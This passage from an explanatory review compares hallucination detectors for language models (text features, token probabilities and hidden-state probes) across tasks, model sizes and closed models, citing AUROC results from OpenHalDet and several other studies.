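Another experiment in the same paper found that a model's internal signals can add information that the text features lack, even when that model didn't write the text. It used the attention of Qwen3-14B as the model read the responses, summarised in 160 numbers per word. On responses from the open models, the 33 text features scored 81.9, attention scored 83.8 and the two together scored 86.6.

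### Sixteen detectors on the same answers

In OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, the three families of detectors had fairly similar average scores, but their best methods differ more. These are the best AUROC values in each family, averaged over the four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters in the main comparison:

| Task | Text | Token probabilities | Internal signals |
|---|---|---|---|
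| Question answering | 68.0 | 74.5 | 79.9 |
| Maths | 77.5 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| Writing code | 65.3 | 70.2 | 70.5 |
| Summarising | 63.1 | 61.4 | 66.0 |
| Choosing and calling software tools | 72.2 | 78.2 | 89.7 |

Internal signals have a large lead on tool use and a moderate one on question answering, but they are barely ahead of token probabilities on maths and code. No detector reached 70 on summaries with any of the four models.

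The comparison in the table favours internal signals in two ways. The benchmark includes eight white-box methods but only four that use text and five that use token probabilities, so the white-box family has more chances to produce a high score. Some of the best white-box methods, including SAPLMA, also learn from labelled answers in the same dataset, while most of the other methods don't use labels. But labels don't explain the whole advantage, since MIND, which trains without them, still averaged 77.4 on question answering, about three points above the best results from token probabilities.

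The cybersecurity study removed the second advantage by training on the same labelled answers for every signal. Hidden states alone then beat all the other signals combined by only 0.7 points for Qwen and 2.3 for Llama on multiple choice, when the baseline included the full response. Adding hidden states still improved the combined detector, so they provided some information that the other signals lacked. But comparing a trained probe with an untrained agreement score can make that contribution look much larger than it is.

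Li and colleagues also compared the detectors' accuracy with their compute use on Llama-3.2-3B. Detectors that need extra samples always used more compute, and the extra compute improved accuracy less on question answering than on reasoning and code.

### Larger and closed models

Most of the models in these studies have open weights and between 3 and 32 billion parameters. OpenHalDet also includes a 70-billion-parameter model, but only in selected tests. *How Language Models Fail* tested a larger and more recent model, Qwen3.5-122B, but combined agreement with token probabilities and didn't use hidden states. Boppana and colleagues probed the much larger DeepSeek-R1, but to predict which option it would choose rather than whether that option was right.

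Long reasoning also takes many tokens to test. Bahuguna tried to repeat the voting experiment on three reasoning models through commercial interfaces, but one wasn't available. MiniMax-M2.7 finished with an answer in only 65 percent of samples, even with a limit of 16,384 tokens. In a small trial, Qwen3.5-9B never produced an answer within 4,096 tokens. Bahuguna didn't report accuracy for these models because scoring only the finished responses would have skewed the results toward questions that need less reasoning.

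Bahuguna, Iwase and others (2026) reported a more encouraging result on reasoning models. They cut reasoning chains short and had the models write the rest again. Correct chains led back to their original answer more often than wrong ones did in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, with a within-question AUROC of 54 to 80.

Users of closed models usually can't read hidden states, and access to token probabilities varies. When *How Language Models Fail* ran its tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and the Claude models returned none. Comparing written reasoning also requires an interface that shows the chain of thought.

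An open model can still be used to check text from a closed one. The verifier probes of Tan and colleagues need only the question and the answer, and those on the two largest verifiers beat the probe on the original model. However, these tests used answers from open models, and the probes still need labelled examples. Itkin did test text from a closed model, GPT-4, by training on responses from five models and testing on the sixth. The AUROC was 78.1 when GPT-4 was the one left out, the lowest of the six, compared with an average of 80.8.
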